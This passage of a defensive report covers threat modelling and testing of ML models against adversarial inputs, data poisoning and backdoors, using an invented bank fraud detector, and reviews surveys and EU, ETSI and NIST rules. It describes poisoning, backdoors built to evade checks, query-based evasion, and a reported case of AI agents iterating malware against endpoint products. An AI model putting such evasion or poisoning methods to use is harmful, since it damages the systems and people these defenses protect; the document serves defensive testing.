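The result applies only to backdoors like the ones the team planted. A team that buys training data and downloads models should therefore plant some backdoors through poisoned data and others by editing a finished model, and design some of them to evade its checks. It should also plant a fair number of each kind, since checks that find all ten planted backdoors could still miss about a quarter of backdoors of that kind. A perfect score would not show that the checks can find the backdoors in Goldwasser and colleagues' theorems, which a dishonest supplier can build so that every efficient check fails.

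## Deciding which attacks to simulate

Running every test described so far could take a security team years, so the team has to choose among them. It can write a threat model that lists who could cause which harm, then design a test for each threat that matters.

A hypothetical bank uses a model to score card payments for fraud. Every month the bank retrains the model on recent payments, labeling a payment as fraud if the customer disputed it and as legitimate otherwise. It also adds labeled payments bought from an outside supplier.

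### From a harm to a list of tests

The team starts by naming a harm, such as refunds for stolen-card payments that the detector approved, or honest customers whose payments it blocked. If the team starts with the model instead, it may simulate attacks that nobody would bother to carry out. Researchers often justify work on tiny perturbations with the example of a subtly altered stop sign that misleads a self-driving car. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) points out that someone who wanted to cause a crash could knock the sign over, which always works and takes no knowledge of machine learning.

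Next, the team lists everyone who can alter what the detector reads or learns from. A thief chooses some fields of each payment, customers create labels when they file disputes, and the supplier controls a whole block of training data. The NIST taxonomy of attacks, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), provides a checklist for this step. An attacker may control training data, inputs, source code or the model itself, and may be able to query the model. The checklist also includes a restriction that applies to some attackers, who can supply training examples but can't choose the labels.

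The checklist helps the team notice less obvious access. For instance, a thief has limited query access because the card terminal shows whether the bank approved the payment. A dishonest supplier who planted a backdoor would also have to make card payments, or work with someone who does, to activate it.

The team then describes what each person knows and can change. "White-box" and "black-box" are too coarse for this, and researchers use them inconsistently. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don’t Compute Gradients*, found that one paper's white-box attacker has the training data while another's does not. Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, use four separate descriptions, whose initials spell FAIL:

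| Dimension | What the team asks | A card thief at the invented bank |
|---|---|---|
| Features | Which features does the attacker know? | Knows the amount, shop and time, but not the card's average spending |
| Algorithm | Does the attacker know the learning method and its parameters? | Can guess the method, but not the parameters |
| Instances | How much of the training data does the attacker have? | Has only the results of earlier attempts |
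| Leverage | Which features can the attacker change, and with what side effects? | Can change the amount, shop and time, and each purchase also alters the card's history |

An attacker can sometimes change a feature without seeing it. The thief never sees the card's average spending, but every purchase shifts it. Suciu and colleagues also observe that security companies often keep their features secret rather than their algorithm, whereas earlier transfer tests mostly varied the algorithm. The bank's transfer test should therefore train the substitute model without the fields a thief can't see.

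Estimating cost and likelihood is harder. MITRE, a US nonprofit research organization, maintains ATLAS, a public catalog of techniques for attacking AI systems. In 2025 it added a "maturity" field that records how much evidence there is for each technique, according to MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025). A "feasible" technique, for example, has worked in a research or academic setting. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report that users can now filter the catalog by maturity, and that several large banks contributed to the project. MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense (CTID) based its first scenarios for imitating attacks on prompt injection against chatbots, so a bank would have to write its own for a fraud detector. MITRE's separate Fight Fraud Framework may help, since it describes fraudsters' tactics, according to MITRE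 CTID's *Blog Posts*.

A case study in ATLAS doesn't necessarily mean that a criminal has used the technique. Vassilev and colleagues point out that several of the malware and email cases were only demonstrations by researchers, although CyberDefenders' glossary entry *MITRE ATLAS* describes the case studies as real attacks on real systems.

Finally, the team turns each serious threat into a test and sets the pass mark before seeing any results. The team has to choose this mark itself because the frameworks don't provide one. Vassilev and colleagues decline to recommend how much risk an organization should accept, because this depends on the application. ATLAS can show that a technique has worked somewhere, but not how likely someone is to use it against this bank next year. FAIL describes a possible attacker, but not how common such attackers are.

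### How realistic should the attacker be?

Researchers disagree about whether a team should spend its time on attackers who calculate gradients. Apruzzese and colleagues searched a public database of AI incidents and found no evidence that any stemmed from the kind of adversarial inputs researchers study. They also obtained several thousand phishing pages that a security company's detector could not classify confidently in July 2022. Most were unlike anything in the training data. Vassilev and colleagues report that Apruzzese's study identified 100 adversarial pages, whose makers had used simple methods such as cropping, masking or blurring images.

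Fraudsters have attacked face recognition in similar ways. ID.me, a service that US state agencies used to check identities, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool it in the second half of 2020. People wore masks or used deepfakes or pictures of someone else. According to prosecutors, one man used wigs to get fake driver's licenses past the service as part of a $2.5 million unemployment fraud.

The phishing evidence would not include pages that fooled the detector completely, because the company supplied pages that its detector was unsure about. It's also hard to tell from a finished page what method its maker used. Apruzzese and colleagues asked whether real attackers compute gradients and answered, "We cannot prove it (yet)."

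A noise test is a poor imitation of attackers, even those who only guess. A phisher who blurs an image has a reason to think it will help and can keep using whatever works. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector with as few queries as possible, the first- and third-placed teams relied entirely on their knowledge of the field. The winners used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. Counting queries alone would therefore have missed much of the effort the attack took. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defenses from leading security conferences and found that only three gave any cost in dollars and none measured the human effort.

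The case against gradient-based tests is stronger for some systems than for others. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that gradient-based attacks are impractical against intrusion detectors, because outsiders have no access to the model's gradients and these systems aren't designed to answer their queries. Facebook's spam detector has four layers, and a spammer gets no immediate answer from it. A card thief does get an immediate answer, but the bank can block the card after a few attempts.

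Realism can also make a test harsher. Gilmer and colleagues criticize most research on defenses for letting the attacker make only a small change to a randomly chosen input. They found no convincing real case of an attacker bound by that limit. Someone streaming a pirated boxing match, for example, can crop the picture heavily because the viewers don't mind. To show the danger of testing only small changes, they took a digit classifier that nobody had yet broken within its perturbation budget and drew lines at random angles across the images. People could still read the digits, but it typically took only six tries to cause an error.

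An attacker may be able to submit ordinary, unaltered inputs and wait for the model to make a mistake, which Gilmer and colleagues call a test set attack. If the bank's detector misses 10% of ordinary stolen-card payments, and the misses are independent, a thief who tries one payment on each of seven cards has a 52% chance of getting at least one through. A defense that lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs makes this attack more likely to succeed.

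Whether such a defense is worthwhile depends on how often attackers appear. Suppose it lowers clean accuracy from $a_0$ to $a_1$ and raises accuracy under attack from $b_0$ to $b_1$. If attackers supply a share $q$ of the inputs, the defended model makes fewer mistakes overall when

$$q > \frac{a_0-a_1}{(a_0-a_1)+(b_1-b_0)}.$$

In one comparison that Gilmer and colleagues reproduce, a defense was worthwhile only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. For the image classifier in PRBench, adversarial training lowered accuracy on clean inputs by 11 points and raised accuracy under attack by 46.34 points, which puts the threshold at about 19%.

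Fraud is much rarer than that, but missing it can cost more than blocking an honest payment. If 0.17% of payments were fraudulent, every fraudster attacked the model, and the fraud detector had PRBench's figures, a missed fraud would have to cost about 140 times as much as a false alarm for the defense to be worthwhile.

Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote the paper, disagreed with its emphasis on how many errors a model makes. In a separate subsection he argued that security depends more on whether errors are easy to find, repeatable and common to many models. A single-step gradient search covers a tiny part of the input space, yet it reliably finds errors in most undefended models.

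The main argument for strong tests is that a defender has to prepare for attacks that nobody has tried yet. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner make this point in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), their study of defenses that obscure gradients. Keeping the model secret offers only limited protection. Vassilev and colleagues cite researchers who evaded Proofpoint's email filter by training their own model and using what they learned from it. Nasr and colleagues, who studied Gmail's file sorting, expect an attacker without gradients to search much as they did, by trying random changes and keeping the best.

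Secrecy can still make attacks harder. Research papers have reported black-box attacks with success rates above 95% using fewer than 1,000 queries, but *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* finds that such attacks are less effective against real cloud services. Apruzzese and colleagues also see value in defenses that stop only attackers with limited knowledge, since those attackers are more common.

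Much of the disagreement goes away if the team separates what the simulated attacker can change from how the tester looks for the worst change. The allowed changes should match those a real attacker could make as closely as possible, including any large and obvious ones. The tester's search can be much stronger than a real attacker's, because the tester is trying to find a weakness before someone else finds it by luck or persistence. The remaining dispute is about how much a bank should spend to fix a weakness that only a well-informed attacker could find, which depends on the bank's estimates of cost and harm.

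### Choosing the search

Even with a clear threat model, the team can't look up the strongest search in a paper. Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2023), in *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, broke well-known gradient-based attacks into interchangeable parts. They had four loss functions, three ways of choosing which features to change, three measures of size, four optimizers and two optional steps that could each be on or off. Together these give

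$$4\times3\times3\times4\times2\times2 = 576$$

combinations, of which 568 were new. They ran all of them on seven datasets covering images, phishing, malware and network intrusion.

An attack that does well with a small budget may do badly with a large one, so they compared whole curves. For each budget, they took the lowest accuracy that any of the 576 had reached, and then measured how far each attack's own curve lay above that line. They also let the budget include computing time:

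$$\text{budget used} = \text{size of the change} + \theta \times \text{time taken},$$

where $\theta$ is larger for an attacker who is short of time.

No attack was best for every dataset and threat model. For attacks that limit the largest change to any one feature, the rankings were almost the same on two sets of network records, but rankings from other datasets did not carry over to CIFAR-10. Defending the model could also change the rankings. In one test on handwritten digits, the ten best attacks against an ordinary network had a median rank of 445 against an adversarially trained one. A team that adversarially trains its model and then tests it with the attack that worked best before could get a very misleading result.

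The study covered only white-box attacks, ignored domain constraints and counted any wrong answer as a success, so its rankings don't show which search is best for card payments. The bank should run several searches on its own model, count a payment as vulnerable if any of them succeeds, and repeat the comparison after adding a defense.

### The bank's four tests

The team considers four threats. It runs its tests on copies of the data and the model, so they don't affect real payments or customers. All the amounts, limits and pass marks below are invented.

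| Threat | Access and cost to the attacker | Harm | Test | Stopping rule and pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | No attacker; typing mistakes and missing fields | Blocked customers and some missed fraud | Add errors to 3,000 recent payments at the rate seen in the bank's logs | Stop after one run at that rate and one at double; pass if under 1% of decisions change |
| Rule-abiding changes | A stolen card and some payment fields; low cost | Refunds for fraud | Search for valid changes to 1,000 frauds that the detector caught | Stop when doubling the search adds less than 1 point; pass if at most 5% get through in ten tries |
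| Coordinated false disputes | Many customer accounts, at $50 each | The detector blocks honest customers of one shop | Add false disputes about that shop, then retrain | Stop at 200 accounts, the most that $10,000 buys; pass if blocked payments there rise by under 2 points |
| Poisoned outside dataset | Control of the supplier's data; high cost | The detector approves payments that carry a trigger | Plant harmless backdoors in copies of the dataset and run the usual checks | Stop at the first one missed, or after 30 found; pass only if the checks find all 30 |

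The second test needs two versions. In the realistic one, the simulated thief sees only whether each payment went through and gets ten tries per card. In the other, the search has full access to the model and unlimited tries. If the detector passes only the realistic version, the bank is relying on the model's secrecy and the ten-try limit, and should be careful about relaxing either. If the full-access search finds fewer evasions than the limited one, which Gilmer and colleagues call "hardness inversion", the full-access search is probably faulty. With 1,000 payments and a true rate near 5%, chance can move the result by about 1.4 points either way, so a measured 4.5% would be too close to the pass mark to show whether the detector passes.

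As a control for the false disputes, the team adds an equal number of randomly chosen wrong labels to another copy of the data. It also repeats the simulation over several monthly retrainings, because disputes from one month may still be in the training data the next. Vassilev and colleagues say that ordinary performance figures usually reveal poisoning that damages a whole model, but one shop's customers are too few to affect those figures much.

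Before testing the purchased dataset, the bank should train the detector without it. If detection is just as good, the bank can stop buying the data, which removes the threat and makes the test unnecessary. If the data is useful, the bank should run the test. Finding all 30 planted backdoors would put the miss rate for backdoors of that kind below about 10%, with 95% confidence.

### How one assumption changes the order

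The team ranks threats by multiplying the estimated chance of each one in a year by the loss it would cause. The scores here are illustrative. In the first version, an employee investigates every dispute before it becomes a training label. In the second, the bank saves money by accepting disputes automatically, which raises the estimated chance of successful false disputes from 10% to 50%. The team keeps every other estimate the same.

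| Threat | Chance in a year | Loss if it happens | Expected loss with review | Expected loss without review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-abiding changes | 60% | $2 million | $1.2 million | $1.2 million |
| Coordinated false disputes | 10%, or 50% without review | $3 million | $300,000 | $1.5 million |
| Random noise | 100% | $150,000 | $150,000 | $150,000 |
| Poisoned outside dataset | 1% | $10 million | $100,000 | $100,000 |

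Without the review, false disputes move from second place to first. The two threats swap places when the chance of successful false disputes reaches 40%, since 40% of $3 million is $1.2 million. The team therefore only needs to judge whether the chance is well below or well above 40%.

The order at the bottom of the list is much less certain. The poisoned dataset would rank above random noise if its chance were 2% instead of 1%, and nobody can estimate the chance of such a rare event that precisely. The noise test is quick to run, so the team may as well do it first, even though it ranks third.

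Monthly retraining can lower the estimate for altered inputs and raise the one for poisoning. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) argues that altered inputs are especially impractical against detectors that keep changing. But retraining also gives attackers a regular chance to influence the model. Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning difficult to carry out in the real world, yet all three real cases they describe involved systems that kept learning from new data. One was Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft withdrew in 2016 after users corrupted it in less than a day. Another was VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, where someone caused a ransomware family to be misclassified by submitting many similar samples of it.

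The bank should therefore redo its scores whenever it changes how payments get their labels, even if it leaves the detector's design alone.

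## What organisations test and what rules require

Surveys give some idea of how many real organizations would run tests like those of the imaginary bank in the last section, although the clearest figures date from 2020. For *Adversarial Machine Learning - Industry Perspectives* (2020), Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed 28 organizations, including ten cybersecurity firms and two banks. At each one they spoke to the developer in charge of machine-learning models and the person responsible for security. Only three organizations secured their machine-learning systems against attack, 22 did not, and three, all government bodies, gave no satisfactory answer. Only five of the 28 had a working knowledge of such attacks.

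The interviewers also asked which attack would hurt each organization most. Poisoning got 10 votes, model theft six, backdoors four and adversarial inputs two. Each organization had one vote, but the published counts add up to 29, so one of them must be wrong. Kumar and colleagues suggest that poisoning came first because people remembered Tay, Microsoft's corrupted chatbot. The votes measure what people feared, and few voters knew much about the subject.

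### Attacks that practitioners have met

In *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues asked 139 practitioners whether anyone had ever circumvented their AI systems, and 24 (17.3%) said yes. From the practitioners' descriptions, the researchers classified six of these cases as data breaches, four as ordinary attacks such as the theft of computing power, and five (3.6% of the sample) as attacks on machine learning. The other nine descriptions were too vague to classify.

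Even some of those five are doubtful. Two involved self-driving cars that misread images, and the people who reported them doubted anyone had caused the errors on purpose. A third involved job applicants who spammed a hiring system. The last two involved poisoning. One of those reports was vague, but the other described training-data labelers at a partner company who feared automation would replace them and stalled or sabotaged the work.

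That last case undercuts the most common reason participants gave for dismissing poisoning, that outsiders couldn't reach their training data, because the saboteurs had legitimate access. Another participant, answering a different question, described users who tested comments to learn what a spam filter would block and then shared what they learned. A third had seen a malware detector get worse after retraining, as if someone had poisoned it, but the cause was a badly configured filter that let one common malware family dominate the data.

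In a 2025 poll of 3,000 British and American security leaders, 26% said their organizations had suffered a data poisoning attack, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *A Quarter of UK and US Firms Suffer Data Poisoning Attacks*. Censuswide ran the poll for ISMS.online, which sells a compliance platform, as Security Boulevard's *Survey Surfaces Rising Tide of Cyberattacks Involving AI* (2025) notes. Poisoning may have become more common since 2022, when two of 139 practitioners described it. But Grosse and colleagues would have reported 17.3% instead of 3.6% if they hadn't checked the answers to their yes-or-no question. The magazine mentions no similar check on the 26%.

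Both surveys also miss attacks that nobody noticed, and no reliable count exists to compare them with. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2024) found that reporting of AI security incidents still lacked practical standards.

There is better evidence that attackers search for ways past malware detection. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) describes an attacker that the security company found inside a customer's network in May 2026. About a dozen AI agents were writing malware and testing it against three companies' endpoint protection products, with each product on its own virtual machine. The agents saved every result and improved on it in the next round, and the attacker later used the output to deploy ransomware. This is a vendor's own account, and such products contain more than a machine-learning model. Still, the method resembles the query-based searches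 described earlier much more than random noise. By running the products on separate machines, the attacker also avoided anything like the bank's limit of ten tries.

Security staff now seem to think about these attacks without being asked. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 people from security operations centers at 17 organizations about language models in security work. The interviews took place between January 2025 and April 2026. The researchers left data poisoning and prompt injection off their list of risks, but participants kept bringing them up. All 25 already had experience with language models, so they may be better informed than most of their colleagues.

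Developers may be less alert to attacks. In *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 people and found that those with an education in security tended to be more concerned about attacks. They found no clear link between concern and an education in machine learning, but the sample is too small to settle the matter.

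### How real systems compare with research assumptions

In a larger survey, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, asked 271 practitioners who could reach their data and models. They then compared the answers with what published attacks assume:

| What the attacker needs | Assumption in research papers | What practitioners reported |
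|---|---|---|
| Access to training data | 13 of 16 poisoning papers altered 10% to 30% of the data | 71.6% kept it closed to outsiders; 6.6% made it public |
| Access to training data and later inputs | Usual for backdoors | 4.7% gave outsiders both |
| The model's internals and its inputs | Usual for white-box attacks | 4.1% gave outsiders both |
| Permission to submit many inputs | 8 of 11 black-box papers needed 100 to 1,000 | 36.5% allowed none, about 16% fewer than 100, 4.8% from 100 to 1,000, and about 16% any number |

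Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers often assume too much in the attacker's favour. The last row overstates the mismatch, as they acknowledge, because an attack that needs 100 queries also works on a system that allows a million. About 29% of participants allowed at least 100 queries.

The first row is also less reassuring than it looks. Among practitioners who kept their final training data closed, 10% took more than three-quarters of it from public sources, where someone could have altered it before they collected it. Nearly half of all participants fine-tuned models made by someone else, which could already have contained a backdoor. For language models, Souly and colleagues' results suggest that the share of data an attacker controls may be the wrong measure of risk.

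The 4.1% figure is a good reason not to assume that a typical attacker has access to the model's internals, but it doesn't justify avoiding white-box tests. The survey also found that datasets in practice often have fewer features than those in research, so a noise test may miss less on them than it would on an image classifier.

### What developers and red teams publish

A published attack test is useful if it specifies what the simulated attacker knew, what the attacker could change and how often the attack succeeded. The Gmail study reports all three for a system in daily use.

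The poisoning results described earlier come from models that researchers prepared for experiments, so they don't show whether a company has tested its own products for poison. Customers have trouble finding out for themselves. *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (2026) describes a US government meeting on software supply chains in July 2025, where participants pointed out that language models' training data isn't public and didn't know how to work around this.

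In the 2025 poll, 86% of security leaders said they felt prepared for data poisoning. Their confidence is much weaker evidence than a test, because the figure does not measure how often an attack succeeds against a particular model.

A company that publishes no results may still have run tests. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), which draws on 22 interviews, notes that companies often red-team their systems (attack them to find flaws) in confidential settings. A company also has good reason not to publish a weakness before fixing it.

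A company's announcement that it has red-teamed a model reveals little on its own. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) reports that the field has no consensus on what red-teaming should cover or how to judge it. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) criticizes AI red teams for concentrating on the model and ignoring easier ways to cause the same harm. A red team could spend weeks trying to get a chatbot to misbehave without examining the training data.

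### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, covers both poisoning and adversarial inputs. Article 15(5) requires high-risk systems to be resilient against outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks, including poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components and inputs designed to make the model err. Article 9 requires providers to manage risks and to test a system before selling it or putting it into service, but neither article prescribes a particular attack test.

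A noise test alone can't satisfy Article 15(5), because its inputs are random rather than designed to make the model err. It is better evidence of compliance with Article 15(4), which covers resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies.

Many security-sensitive models fall outside these rules. The Act's Annex III classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk but exempts systems that detect financial fraud, as the leasing industry group Leaseurope points out. A European bank's loan model would therefore be covered but its fraud detector would not, even though the fraud detector faces attackers every day. Loan models need protection too, as Zeng and colleagues showed by attacking one. Recital 55, part of the Act's explanatory text, also excludes components used solely for cybersecurity from the "safety components" of critical infrastructure, which probably leaves out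 most malware and intrusion detectors.

The duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that took effect on July 27, postponed them (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). They will now apply from December 2, 2027 to systems listed in Annex III (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026), and from August 2, 2028 to AI that serves as a safety component in products under EU safety law. Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems* says the delay is meant to allow technical standards to be ready before enforcement begins.

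The most relevant standard, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), or prEN 18282, is still a draft. It sets out cybersecurity specifications to support Article 15(5), with separate clauses on testing resistance to poisoning, on adversarial testing and on red-teaming. The adversarial testing clause covers the choice of relevant attacks, the design of the test and assumptions about the attacker's knowledge. A tester who had run only a noise test would have no such assumptions to report. The draft lets providers use alternative measures where a technique isn't reasonably attainable, as long as they justify the choice in their technical documentation.

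The draft's definition of an adversarial example is weak. It covers any input with a "small perturbation" that makes the system behave in a very different and unwanted way. Taken literally, this includes random noise that happens to cause such behaviour and excludes the heavily cropped video that Gilmer and colleagues describe. A note adds that attacks rely on carefully crafting or selecting such inputs, and a separate definition of model evasion doesn't limit the size of the change. The definition of data poisoning is usefully broad because it includes data that a system retrieves while running, such as the altered library example in Apurba and colleagues' intrusion detector.

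The draft's public enquiry ran from May 15 to July 14, 2026, according to CEN's *prEN 18282* (2026). The usual next step is a formal vote, but AI standards can now skip it if the enquiry goes well. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes this as exceptional and temporary. If prEN 18282 takes this route, any comments on its testing clauses will have to wait for the next version. The final standard will be voluntary. Once the EU has formally listed it, providers who follow it will be presumed to comply with the matching parts of the Act, but they can also show compliance in other ways.

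### ETSI and NIST guidance

ETSI, another European standards body, adopted a finished standard, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems*, in December 2025. It is voluntary and applies to AI systems generally, so a bank could use it for a fraud detector. An organisation that follows the standard must analyse threats, design its systems to withstand adversarial attacks, and test every model it releases as part of a security assessment. The threat analysis should address data poisoning. The standard doesn't specify an attack test, a number of attempts or a pass mark.

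A developer who ran only a noise test might therefore meet the literal wording of the testing provision, but would have no evidence that the system meets the separate requirement to withstand adversarial attacks.

The ETSI standard is more specific about records than about tests. It warns that developers will probably discover poison in public data only after training, "if at all". They must therefore document where the data came from and how they used it, and should record the web address and date of each source. They must also release cryptographic hashes (short codes that change if a file changes) for model components they supply to others, so customers can check that nobody has altered them. Developers must repeat their data checks when they revise a model in response to user feedback, which would cover the imaginary bank's monthly retraining on customer disputes.

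A companion document on how to assess conformity, which may give more detailed advice, was still in development in January 2026, according to WiredGov. An earlier ETSI report on security testing lists adversarial attacks separately from fuzzing, in which a program feeds a system many altered inputs to see what breaks.

NIST's guidance is voluntary. In its AI Risk Management Framework (2023), NIST asks organizations to identify risks, then evaluate and document a system's security and resilience, but it lets them choose the tests. Its taxonomy of attacks helps them make that choice.

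| Document | Status in December 2026 | Main demand | Particular attack test? | Is a noise test enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15(5) | Law; applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | Suitable measures against attacks | No | No |
| prEN 18282 | Draft at last recorded stage | Risk assessment, measures and testing | Kinds of test, including adversarial and poisoning tests | No |
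| ETSI standard | In force, voluntary | Threat analysis, secure design and testing | No | Perhaps for the testing provision, but not for the whole standard |
| NIST framework | In use, voluntary | Risk assessment and evaluation | No | No, if attackers are among the identified risks |

A developer could satisfy a rule requiring adversarial testing with a weak search for adversarial inputs. Rajhans and Khawarey's phishing detector looked almost immune under one search and vulnerable under another, and a developer could truthfully report either result as the outcome of an adversarial test. An auditor therefore needs to ask which searches the developer ran and whether a stronger one changed the result.
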